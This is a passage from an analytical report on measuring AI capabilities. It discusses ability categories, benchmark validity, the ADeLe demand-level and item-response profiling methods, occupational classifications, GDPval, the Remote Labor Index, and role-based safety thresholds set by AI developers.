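The third reason is weaker now that a single model can take most written tests. The fourth still applies. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains that developers who know the type of question in an intelligence test can work out a general solution themselves and write it into a program. The program may get a high score, but the score reflects the developers' intelligence. Hernández-Orallo reports that systems built for such tests could do nothing else.

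Hernández-Orallo also objects to the categories themselves. A single human ability may group unlike processes only because they correlate in our species, and similar processes may count as separate abilities because different parts of the brain handle them. The history of games suggests that the similarities humans see between tasks are a poor guide to AI. Chess and Go look like related tests of planning, but computers took about 20 years longer to reach top human level at Go, and did so with a very different approach.

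The chapter's alternative is a list of 14 abilities for both people and machines, drawn from research on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. The list separates two abilities if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. This removes some human bias, but the standard is too easy to meet, because one can conceive of a system that adds correctly but cannot subtract. Data is needed to determine whether AI systems actually have one ability without the other.

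### What benchmark names promise

Many AI benchmarks are named after an ability, but their developers often give no evidence that they measure it. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

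Some of the benchmarks' faults are simple. A fifth of them required answers in a particular format, so a model could reason correctly and still lose points for formatting. Other benchmarks reuse questions from human exams. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score may not predict how well a model handles the awkward amounts on a real invoice. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmark developers should publish results for individual questions, because many such problems are visible only there.

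Another common mistake is to go straight from a vague idea to a set of questions. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue for an intermediate step, in which researchers define the concept precisely and state which observable results would reflect it. For example, MATH and FrontierMath both test "mathematical reasoning", but MATH was designed with problem-solving in mind and FrontierMath with contributions to mathematical research. A low correlation between scores on the two could mean that one is a bad test, or that they are good tests of different things.

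Whether a test result is good evidence also depends on the conclusion someone draws from it. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) consider a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is fairly good evidence that it can answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. A benchmark can therefore support a narrower claim about tasks even when it does not establish an ability.

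### Reasons to keep human categories

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop new constructs for AI based on how AI systems differ from one another. This is difficult because the systems change so quickly. If Krakauer is right, the factors of 2023 had already begun to break up by late 2024. Human abilities change far more slowly, which is one reason the OECD based its scales on them.

Human categories are also widely understood. An official who reads that a system has a poor memory can guess what might go wrong if a tax office used it, but would learn nothing from a low score on "factor 2". Human categories are also matched to human work through O*NET, which rates hundreds of occupations on its 52 abilities. No comparable database exists for factors found in language models.

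These are good reasons to use human categories to describe tasks. Reading a long contract requires memory, for example, whether the reader is a lawyer or a language model. But these reasons are not evidence that a model has a single capacity called memory that works equally well on contracts, conversations and software. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this gap by listing construct validity among the uncertainties that testers should report with a cognitive profile. Researchers would do best to treat a human category as a hypothesis about AI systems that they can test, and they may have to split, merge or drop the category.

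AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can experiment on the model being tested. They can give every model the same practice before a test, reorder the answers, or train a copy on one kind of task and see which other results change. If training on one memory task improves scores on other memory tasks but not on arithmetic, that is better evidence for a separate memory ability than a correlation across models.

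### Empirical requirements for an ability category

None of the factor studies above tests everything that a valid category needs. To treat "memory", for example, as an ability of AI systems, researchers would have to show that it meets these requirements:

1. They defined the ability before choosing the tests, including what it leaves out.
2. Several tests of the ability, in different formats, agree across models.
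3. Those tests agree more with one another than with tests of other abilities, even among models of similar size and release date.
4. Scores on the ability predict results on new tasks better than an overall average does.
5. The pattern appears again in a second sample, and does not depend on counting close relatives of one model many times.
6. Leaked answers, answer formats and other unrelated demands do not explain the scores.
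7. Where possible, experiments that change performance on one test of the ability also change the others, and have less effect on tests of different abilities.
8. For comparisons with people, the tests relate to the ability in the same way in both groups.

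## How can the level of an ability be measured?

An average benchmark score is a poor guide to what an AI system can do, because the score also depends on how hard the questions were. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a comparison to high jumping. An athlete who has cleared the bar in 85% of attempts may be a champion or a beginner, depending on how high the bar was. It is more useful to know that the athlete can clear two metres, since anyone can then predict success at 1.8 metres and failure at three. To measure an AI system's ability in this way, testers need to know how much of the ability each question requires. They also need a method for working out the system's level from its right and wrong answers.

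### Demand levels

A question's demand level is how much of a given ability it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of rating demand levels called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

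ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five are for knowledge of broad fields, such as the natural sciences. The other two are for features that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or on the internet, where a model could have memorized the answer. Volume is how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, ten simple additions give more chances to make a mistake than one does, but they don't require more quantitative reasoning.

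A written rubric for each scale describes the levels from 0 (not required) to 5+ and gives three examples of each. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis of ADeLe results from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, quotes some of the descriptions:

| Level | Knowledge of an academic field | Spatial and physical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None needed | Copying text without regard to its layout |
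| 3 | High school | Predicting where a ball thrown in a mild wind will land |
| 5 | Graduate education or beyond | Writing assembly instructions for a complex mechanical device |

The same question can have very different levels on different scales. In one psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but it is level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

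Rating thousands of questions by hand would be slow, so Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five members of the research team checked a sample of 50 questions per scale. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with their consensus at an average of 0.86, on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. The five people had agreed with one another at 0.83 before discussing their differences, though people who knew the rubrics less well might have agreed less.

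### From demand levels to an ability score

To measure a model's ability on one scale, testers use only the questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other. They plot the share of correct answers at each level of demand and fit a logistic curve, much as METR does with task length. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. An ability of 4 means that the model should correctly answer about half of such questions at level 4, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

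For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, 3,785 questions met this condition for knowledge of the natural sciences. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability score was 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability score at 4.3. Unlike the results of factor analysis, the score also doesn't depend on which other models the testers examine.

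Demand levels can also explain results that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, although both benchmarks supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question needs these at levels 2, 1 and 0, while hard OlymMATH questions need them at about level 4 and sometimes 5. Someone who saw only one score could conclude that the model reasons very well or hardly at all. Its 59.1% on GPQA has a different explanation, because Zhou and colleagues found that GPQA requires less reasoning but more knowledge of science than the easy part of OlymMATH, where the model scored 61.8%.

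Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step did better at quantitative and logical reasoning and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested that last ability.

The method works less well for a model with very uneven abilities. *Tracking AI progress* gives the example of a question at level 4 for formal sciences and level 3 for natural sciences, given to a model whose abilities in those fields are 6 and 1. The model will probably fail because its ability in natural sciences is too low. But the failure counts against its score for formal sciences, where the question's level is higher, and the testers leave the question out when they calculate its score for natural sciences.

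### Predicting success on new questions

If demand levels capture what makes questions hard for AI, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, using the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this approach with two others that used the text of the question. One used a small language model further trained for this purpose, and the other used numerical representations of the words.

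The scores below are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random question the model got right above a random question it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Where the new questions came from | Demand levels | Language model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the predictor had seen | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
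| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand levels had their clearest advantage on new benchmarks, which matter most to someone deciding whether to use a model for unfamiliar work. This advantage is good evidence that the ratings reflect difficulty for AI as well as for people. The predictions were worse for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the prediction score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of very hard questions.

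The test is weaker evidence for the ability scores, because the predictors learned directly from each model's results and did not use its profile. It is also unclear whether all 18 scales are needed. Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported that six scales predicted about as well as all 18, but Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote that no subset came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power.

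The ADeLe Team notes that METR's time horizon resembles the volume scale and argues that one scale predicts and explains less than several. It also contrasts ADeLe with the OECD's indicators, where experts assign levels instead of calculating them from test results.

### Newer models and higher levels

The first version of ADeLe, from March 2025, no longer has questions hard enough to measure the strongest AI models. *Tracking AI progress* covers 21 models and finds that at least one has passed level 5 on every scale. No question is rated above 5, so scores beyond that point depend on how reliably a model answers questions well below its limit. A model that never misses those questions can probably answer harder ones, but measuring how much harder would require adding more difficult questions to the test.

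Zhou and colleagues plan to keep the existing rubrics and apply a second set, from 5 to 10+, only to questions rated 5+ on the first, so old ratings would remain valid. The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, invites other researchers to add levels, scales and benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reuses the rubrics in a study of propensities, meaning how a system tends to behave rather than what it can do.

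### Eighteen abilities become eight

Prunty and colleagues adapted the method to profile AI systems for work. They wrote new rubrics for 18 abilities from cognitive science, including planning, language, several kinds of memory, and theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe and want). They chose abilities that employers take for granted in human applicants, such as object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight). Each rubric has levels from 0 to 5. For theory of mind, solving a Sudoku alone is level 0, and recognizing that someone hitting a coconut with a rock wants the food inside is level 1.

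They then had two models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, rate 19,576 questions from 22 benchmarks on every ability. The models agreed best on theory of mind, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation was only 0.09 for attention and inhibitory control, and −0.03 for prospective memory, which is remembering to do what one had planned. Prunty and colleagues dropped both abilities.

A second measure of agreement, the share of questions on which the two models' ratings were within one level of each other, would not have shown the problem. For prospective memory that share was 82%, higher than for three of the abilities that Prunty and colleagues kept. When most ratings fall within a narrow range, two raters can be close on nearly every question and still disagree about which questions are harder.

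For the other 16 abilities, Prunty and colleagues averaged the two sets of ratings. After they removed questions with missing or invalid ratings, 19,535 remained. Many of the abilities rose and fell together, because a question that needed a lot of planning, for example, usually needed a lot of mental simulation too. A system's answers could not then show which of the two it lacked. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged abilities with similar demands, which left eight:

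| Final ability | Abilities merged into it | Questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | – | 100% |
| Information integration and control | Working memory, cognitive flexibility, metacognition, pattern recognition | 100% |
| Semantic memory (facts) | – | 99% |
| Action planning and simulation | Planning, procedural memory, mental simulation, spatial reasoning | 94% |
| Instrumental reasoning | Causal reasoning, recognizing what things can be used for | 92% |
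| Episodic memory (events) | – | 50% |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind, empathy | 42% |
| Object permanence | – | 36% |

These groups reflect which demands occur together in the 22 benchmarks, so different questions could produce different groups. They are not evidence that working memory and metacognition are one ability in AI systems.

### From margins to probabilities

Unlike the original ADeLe method, the model that Prunty and colleagues use estimates all the abilities at once. It belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the person and the question. For each ability that a question needs, the model calculates a margin:

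margin = *c* − *d*

Here *d* is the demand level and *c* is the logarithm of the system's ability. Working with logarithms means that each extra level multiplies the difficulty by the same factor, about 2.7. The model pools the margins into one number, adds an intercept α, and converts the total *z* into a probability:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

The most important choice is how to pool the margins. An average lets a strength make up for a weakness, as when someone with a poor memory for intentions plans the day carefully. A minimum makes the weakest ability decisive. Excellent spatial reasoning, for example, does not help someone who has never learned to operate a car. The soft minimum lies between the two:

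soft minimum = −(1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τ × margin))

The temperature τ determines how much the weakest ability matters. When τ is near zero, the formula gives the average, and when τ is very high, it gives the minimum.

Suppose that a question about a billing dispute needs language at level 2 and planning at level 3. A system has a *c* of 4 for language and 1 for planning, so its margins are +2 and −2. With τ = 1, the average of e^(−2) and e^2 is (0.14 + 7.39) ÷ 2 = 3.76. The natural logarithm of 3.76 is 1.32, so the pooled margin is −1.32. If the intercept is 0, the three rules predict very different results:

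| Pooling rule | Pooled margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 50% |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | −1.32 | 21% |
| Strict minimum | −2 | 12% |

The soft minimum can raise a system's predicted chance of success when a question requires an additional ability, even though an extra requirement does not make a real task easier. If the question needed only planning, the system's predicted chance of success would be 12%. Adding a language requirement that the system easily meets raises it to 21%, because the formula averages over the abilities a question needs.

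To profile a system, Prunty and colleagues run the calculation in reverse. They start with the same broad range of plausible values for every ability, then use the system's right and wrong answers to narrow each range. This gives a best estimate for each ability with a margin of uncertainty, which stays wide if few questions provide useful evidence.

### Tests on simulated systems

Nobody knows the true abilities of a real AI system, so Prunty and colleagues tested their method on 20 synthetic agents whose abilities they had chosen. They simulated each agent's answers to all the questions and checked whether the method could recover its abilities from those answers.

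With simple averaging, the correlation between true and estimated values averaged 0.79 across the eight abilities. It was only 0.61 for information integration and control, whose effect is hard to isolate because every question involves it. A soft minimum with τ = 1 raised the average to 0.84 and the lowest correlation to 0.76, so Prunty and colleagues used it for real systems.

They also compared two ways of setting the intercept:

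| | Separate intercept for each agent | One shared intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Profile shape | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Overall level | 0.12 | 0.98 |

An agent's overall level is the average of its abilities, and its profile shape is its strengths and weaknesses relative to that average. The method recovers the shape equally well whether each agent has its own intercept or all agents share one. With separate intercepts, it almost completely loses the level, because raising all of an agent's abilities by 1 and lowering its intercept by 1 leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A shared intercept prevents this but makes the levels relative. Adding or removing an agent can shift the levels of all the others, so overall levels from different analyses cannot be compared.

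These tests show that the calculation works if its assumptions are true. They used the same formulas to generate the answers and to interpret them, and all the agents had the same intercept, as the calculation assumes. The tests don't show whether real systems combine their abilities by a soft minimum, which Prunty and colleagues leave to future work.

### Profiles of six systems

The table gives the estimated *c* for each ability, followed by each system's average and the share of all questions it answered correctly.

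| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | o4-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | 6.25 | 6.12 | 6.34 | 5.73 | 6.17 | 2.95 |
| Social cognition | 4.79 | 4.18 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 2.59 | 4.32 |
| Language | 5.03 | 4.96 | 2.90 | 4.93 | 2.22 | 4.07 |
| Information integration | 4.90 | 5.06 | 2.92 | 2.21 | 4.19 | 2.91 |
| Episodic memory | 2.67 | 2.93 | 3.23 | 2.98 | 4.51 | 3.06 |
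| Action planning | 4.25 | 2.37 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 2.31 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 2.05 | 1.30 | −0.51 |
| Object permanence | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.19 | −0.34 | 1.58 |
| **Average** | **3.70** | **3.38** | **2.88** | **2.79** | **2.75** | **2.58** |
| **Correct answers** | **73%** | **68%** | **62%** | **49%** | **56%** | **45%** |

All six systems are older than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, and five of them are smaller, cheaper models. The profiles are therefore more useful for demonstrating the method than for describing current AI.

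The profiles contain information that accuracy alone does not show. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only five percentage points more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Flash, but it was far ahead in action planning and about equal in language. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano have nearly the same average, but GPT-4o-mini is much better at language and GPT-5-nano is much better at integrating information.

Prunty and colleagues conclude that the six profiles have very similar shapes, and that knowledge and language differ relatively little between systems. The second conclusion fits the two Gemini 3 models better than the whole group, whose language estimates range from 2.22 to 5.03. Surprisingly, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest accuracy but by far the highest estimate for object permanence. This could be a real strength, or the measurement model could be assigning successes and failures to the wrong abilities.

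### Can AI models rate the questions?

Using language models to rate tests for language models looks circular. Gemini 3 Flash was both a rater and one of the six systems tested. Prunty and colleagues reply that a rater only applies a rubric, which contains the judgement of human experts. This defence is reasonable because recognizing that a question needs careful planning is easier than answering it. But a rater may still misjudge questions it does not understand, which are likely to be the hardest.

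Averaging two raters' scores removes some of each rater's individual bias, but not the errors they share. GPT-4o, for example, gave higher ratings for cognitive flexibility, and Gemini 3 Flash for semantic memory. For ADeLe, the comparison with human raters and the predictions on new benchmarks provide independent checks. Prunty and colleagues wrote different rubrics, compared their two raters only with each other, and relied on earlier studies for evidence that models and human experts agree. Their ratings would be more convincing if they also predicted which new questions a system gets right.

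### Easy questions and bundled abilities

None of the 19,535 questions has a demand of level 5 on any of the eight final abilities, and few reach level 4. For language, 97% of questions are at level 1 or 2. The estimates of about 5 for language are therefore extrapolated from much easier questions, and a difference between the estimates for two strong systems may depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the systems' answers.

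Merging abilities lowers the top levels further, because the demand for a merged ability is the average of the demands for its parts. For example, action planning combines planning, procedural memory, mental simulation and spatial reasoning, so a question that needs level 4 planning but none of the other three would count as level 1 for action planning. A firm that wanted a system to schedule deliveries could not tell from the merged score whether the system was good at making schedules or at finding routes.

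Even the eight final abilities are not fully separate. A change in the estimate for another ability can often offset a higher estimate of a system's object permanence, so that the model still fits the answers almost as well. Testers need questions that demand a lot of one ability and little of the others, because more questions of the same kind would not solve this. Zhou and colleagues also recommend such questions for ADeLe.

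The questions are also mostly text, and the systems answered them without the tools and external memory that many AI agents have. A program that tracks objects, for example, could make up for a model's weak object permanence.

### Comparing levels across abilities

Prunty and colleagues explicitly do not assume that a level means the same thing on different ability scales, so a system with a 5 for language and a 2 for planning is not necessarily better at language. Their model does assume that one extra level has the same effect on success for every ability. If levels in planning are further apart than levels in language, this assumption will distort the estimates. Comparing two systems on one ability is therefore safer than comparing two abilities of one system. The finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro leads in planning is more secure than the finding that AI is strongest in factual memory and weakest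 in object permanence.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make their levels comparable by linking them to the human population. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) should be able to answer a question at level *l*, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They based this rule on education statistics for the knowledge scales and extended it to the other scales without measuring it.

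They also describe the scales as ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. But by their own rule of thumb, going from level 3 to level 6 makes success 1,000 times rarer, while going from 2 to 4 makes it only 100 times rarer, so "twice as demanding" doesn't correspond to a fixed change in how many people succeed.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, replaced the rule of thumb with estimates from human test results. If a share *p* of the world's population can answer a question, its level is

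*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

where the base *B* may differ between abilities. On a scale with base 10, level 3 would mean that one person in 1,000 succeeds. With base 4, it would mean one in 64. Once Romero and colleagues had adjusted for these differences, AI systems ranked higher against people in knowledge than in other abilities.

No test has a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues gave a language model the results of a known group, such as schoolchildren in an international study, and had it estimate how the whole world would do. They checked the method by using the results of smaller groups to predict those of the full samples they came from. The best versions had low errors, but nobody could check the estimates for people who never take such tests. *Tracking AI progress* considers the method too fragile for now.

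It instead builds an imaginary pupil from real 13- and 14-year-olds' answers to 183 mathematics and science questions in an international study. The imaginary pupil gets a question right whenever more than 20% of the real ones did, which makes it roughly equivalent to someone in the top fifth. Its abilities are then scored in the same way as an AI model's. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, the best models overtook the imaginary pupil on every group of scales where a comparison was possible.

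## What does it mean to say that an AI can do a job?

Ability scores describe an AI system without reference to any job. Employers usually want to know whether a system can do a particular job, and AI developers define some safety thresholds by comparing systems with workers, such as entry-level researchers. Classifying occupations is as legitimate as classifying abilities, and statisticians follow strict rules for doing it. But saying that an AI "can do" a job has at least four meanings, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

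### How statisticians classify occupations

The US Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) covers all work done for pay or profit. It assigns each worker to only one of 867 detailed occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2018 SOC User Guide*. The SOC classifies occupations by the work performed and, in some cases, by skills, education and training, according to the bureau's *Classification principles*.

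When a job fits two SOC occupations, statisticians choose the one that needs more skill or, if both need equal skill, the one that takes more of the worker's time. Someone who teaches both elementary and secondary pupils counts as a secondary teacher. Trainees belong to the occupation they are training for. Workers who fit no listed occupation go into an "All Other" category, so every paid job has a place.

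The International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08) groups occupations by the "skill level" and "skill specialization" needed to perform their tasks competently, according to the ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007). *Special Topic Session (STS)*, a volume of conference papers, explains that specialization covers the field of knowledge, the tools, the materials, and the goods or services produced. The categories form a tree with four layers. For example, lawyers (2611) fall under legal professionals (261), then legal, social and cultural professionals (26), then professionals (2).

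ISCO-08 sorts kinds of work better than it ranks them. Its major groups are numbered, but not by rank. Hunter (2017), in *Options and Possibilities for the Future Revision of the International Standard Classification*, shows how the groups correspond to four skill levels. Professionals are at level 4, technicians at level 3 and elementary occupations at level 1. Clerks, sales workers, farmers, craft workers and machine operators are all at level 2, so a clerk in group 4 does not rank above a machine operator in group 8. Hunter considers level 2 too broad, because some of its occupations need only lower secondary education while others need vocational training after secondary school. Technology is also making level 2 harder to separate from level 3, since trades such as aircraft maintenance now need more technical knowledge.

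*Official Statistics in the AI Era* (2026) proposes adapting ISCO-08 to new occupations and to tasks that people now do with generative AI.

A worker's SOC occupation indicates little about their authority. Licensed and unlicensed people who do the same work normally share a category. Office supervisors are classified separately only if they spend at least 80% of their time supervising. Someone who supervises billing clerks for three-quarters of the week and prepares invoices for the rest is therefore classified as a billing clerk.

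### Four claims about one job

Someone who says that an AI can do a billing clerk's job might mean any of these:

- **It does sample tasks.** The AI computes charges or drafts letters to customers as well as a clerk does.
- **It does all the tasks.** The AI can do everything on O*NET's list of 28, including fixing equipment jams.
- **It fills the role.** The firm lets the AI waive fees and correct accounts, and has settled who answers for its mistakes.
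- **It replaces workers.** Firms employ fewer billing clerks because of the AI.

Success on a small sample of a job's tasks is weak evidence that an AI can do all of them. Suppose an AI can do 24 of a job's 28 tasks. If testers choose five at random, the AI has a 43% chance of passing all five, because 42,504 of the 98,280 possible samples contain none of the four tasks it can't do.

Even an AI that could do all 28 tasks would not automatically hold the role, because the employer would have to give it authority, and some occupations also require a licence. Someone must also answer for its mistakes. If it sends a customer a wrong invoice, for example, the customer will complain to the firm.

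An AI can replace workers without being able to do their whole job. If software takes over half the working hours of ten billing clerks, the firm may keep only five, or it may keep all ten if cheaper billing brings in more customers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the electronic calculator, which automated the job of people who calculated by hand. It could not do the new jobs those workers moved into, because it had none of their general abilities. Mazeika and colleagues expect that an AI that could do all of today's remote work, unlike the calculator, would probably have abilities it could also use in new jobs.

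Dorsey and Oppler proposed judging AI against one occupation from each of O*NET's 23 job families. They did not expect AI to be able to completely replace the workers in any occupation. They thought a study was more likely to identify particular tasks that no longer needed people, and that researchers could then search O*NET for other occupations with the same tasks.

### GDPval

The most prominent tests of AI at work use sample tasks. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it selected the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. The researchers calculated this share by having GPT-4o classify every O*NET task as digital or not, and gave more weight to tasks that were important or frequent.

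Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. People reviewed every task at least three times.

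The main results come from a public subset of five tasks per occupation. Other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's without knowing which was which, spending over an hour on each comparison on average. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of seven models, as equal to or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models would presumably do better.

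Some of this result depends on taste and presentation. Human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. They could also sometimes guess which product was the AI's, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues instructed the same model to check the layout and avoid unusual characters, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

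A score of 47.6% on GDPval does not mean the model could do 47.6% of each job, because the test excludes physical work and any task that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. An occupation can qualify even when 40% of its work is not digital, and none of that work is tested. If billing clerks were included, the tasks might cover computing a charge but not calling the customer about it.

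GDPval tasks also come with all the necessary background, whereas in an office, finding out what a manager wants is often part of the work. Models did worse in a separate experiment that gave them less context.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 tasks in 36 occupations that GDPval doesn't cover, which brings the total to 80 occupations. The median new task takes an expert 4 hours and has six reference files, compared with 2.34 hours and one file for GDPval's public tasks. The combined set still covers fewer than a tenth of the occupations in O*NET.

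### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses larger pieces of work. Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork and added a smaller number from elsewhere. The final set has 240 projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Each includes a client's brief, input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

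An AI passes a project if its work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Three people judge each result and the majority decides. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, partly because many early failures were obvious. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and about 18% of deliverables contained corrupted files.

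In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Better models may explain only part of the increase since 2025, because the test setup also changed. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second AI that criticized the work as a demanding client would, so that the first could revise it. These changes make the test more like real use.

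| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What it samples | Tasks from 44 occupations | Projects from 23 categories of freelance work |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Standard for success | An expert rates the result equal to or better than a professional's | A reasonable client would accept the result, and it is at least as good as a professional's |
| Best score in October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

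The two scores from 2025 come from tests of different work, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Freelance projects more often involve animation, audio or three-dimensional design, and current models did worse on these than on text. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took humans longer, which conflicts with the assumption behind METR's time horizon that longer tasks are harder. Agents wrote some code in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

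The index leaves out much of a freelancer's job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team. They also excluded physical work and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The AI doesn't have to find clients or agree on a price either. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at the excluded work.

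The index does not test occupations either. It takes its categories from Upwork because Mazeika and colleagues found O*NET better suited to long-term occupations than to freelance projects. A score of 41.3% therefore does not establish how much of a graphic designer's job, for example, Fable 5.2 can do.

### Roles as safety thresholds

Some AI developers and forecasters use whole roles as levels of capability. In March 2025 Anthropic set one safety threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult to be confident of this and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

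The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a larger unit, all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers. A model crosses the threshold if it could fully substitute for them at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The acceleration of AI progress described earlier also crosses the threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the "High" level of AI self-improvement as help equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. One sign of the next level, "Critical", is a superhuman research scientist.

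*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, uses roles as a series of milestones. The first is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. With 5% of its computing power, the company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has human research engineers.

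| Source of the threshold | Role it refers to | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Entry-level AI researcher | All the work |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers | All the work, at a competitive cost |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Mid-career research engineer | Help researchers as much as such an assistant would |
| *AI 2027* | Best engineer at an AI company | Only the coding, but much faster and in many copies |

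These thresholds measure different things, although they sound like stages of one career. A model could meet OpenAI's threshold by doing a few of a mid-career engineer's tasks extremely fast, even if it failed at the rest. That model would fall short of Anthropic's 2025 threshold, even though the entry-level researcher it refers to is junior to a mid-career engineer. The definition of a superhuman coder doesn't require the ability to choose which experiments to run, so a system that meets it might also be unable to do all of a junior researcher's work.

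The later milestones in *AI 2027* are a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence. The step from coder to researcher adds tasks, the next raises the quality of the work, and the last extends that quality to all cognitive tasks. The criterion separating one milestone from the next therefore changes at each step. The order is still better justified than that of OpenAI's five levels, because an AI researcher's work includes coding, and all cognitive tasks include AI research.

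### Reasons to use role labels

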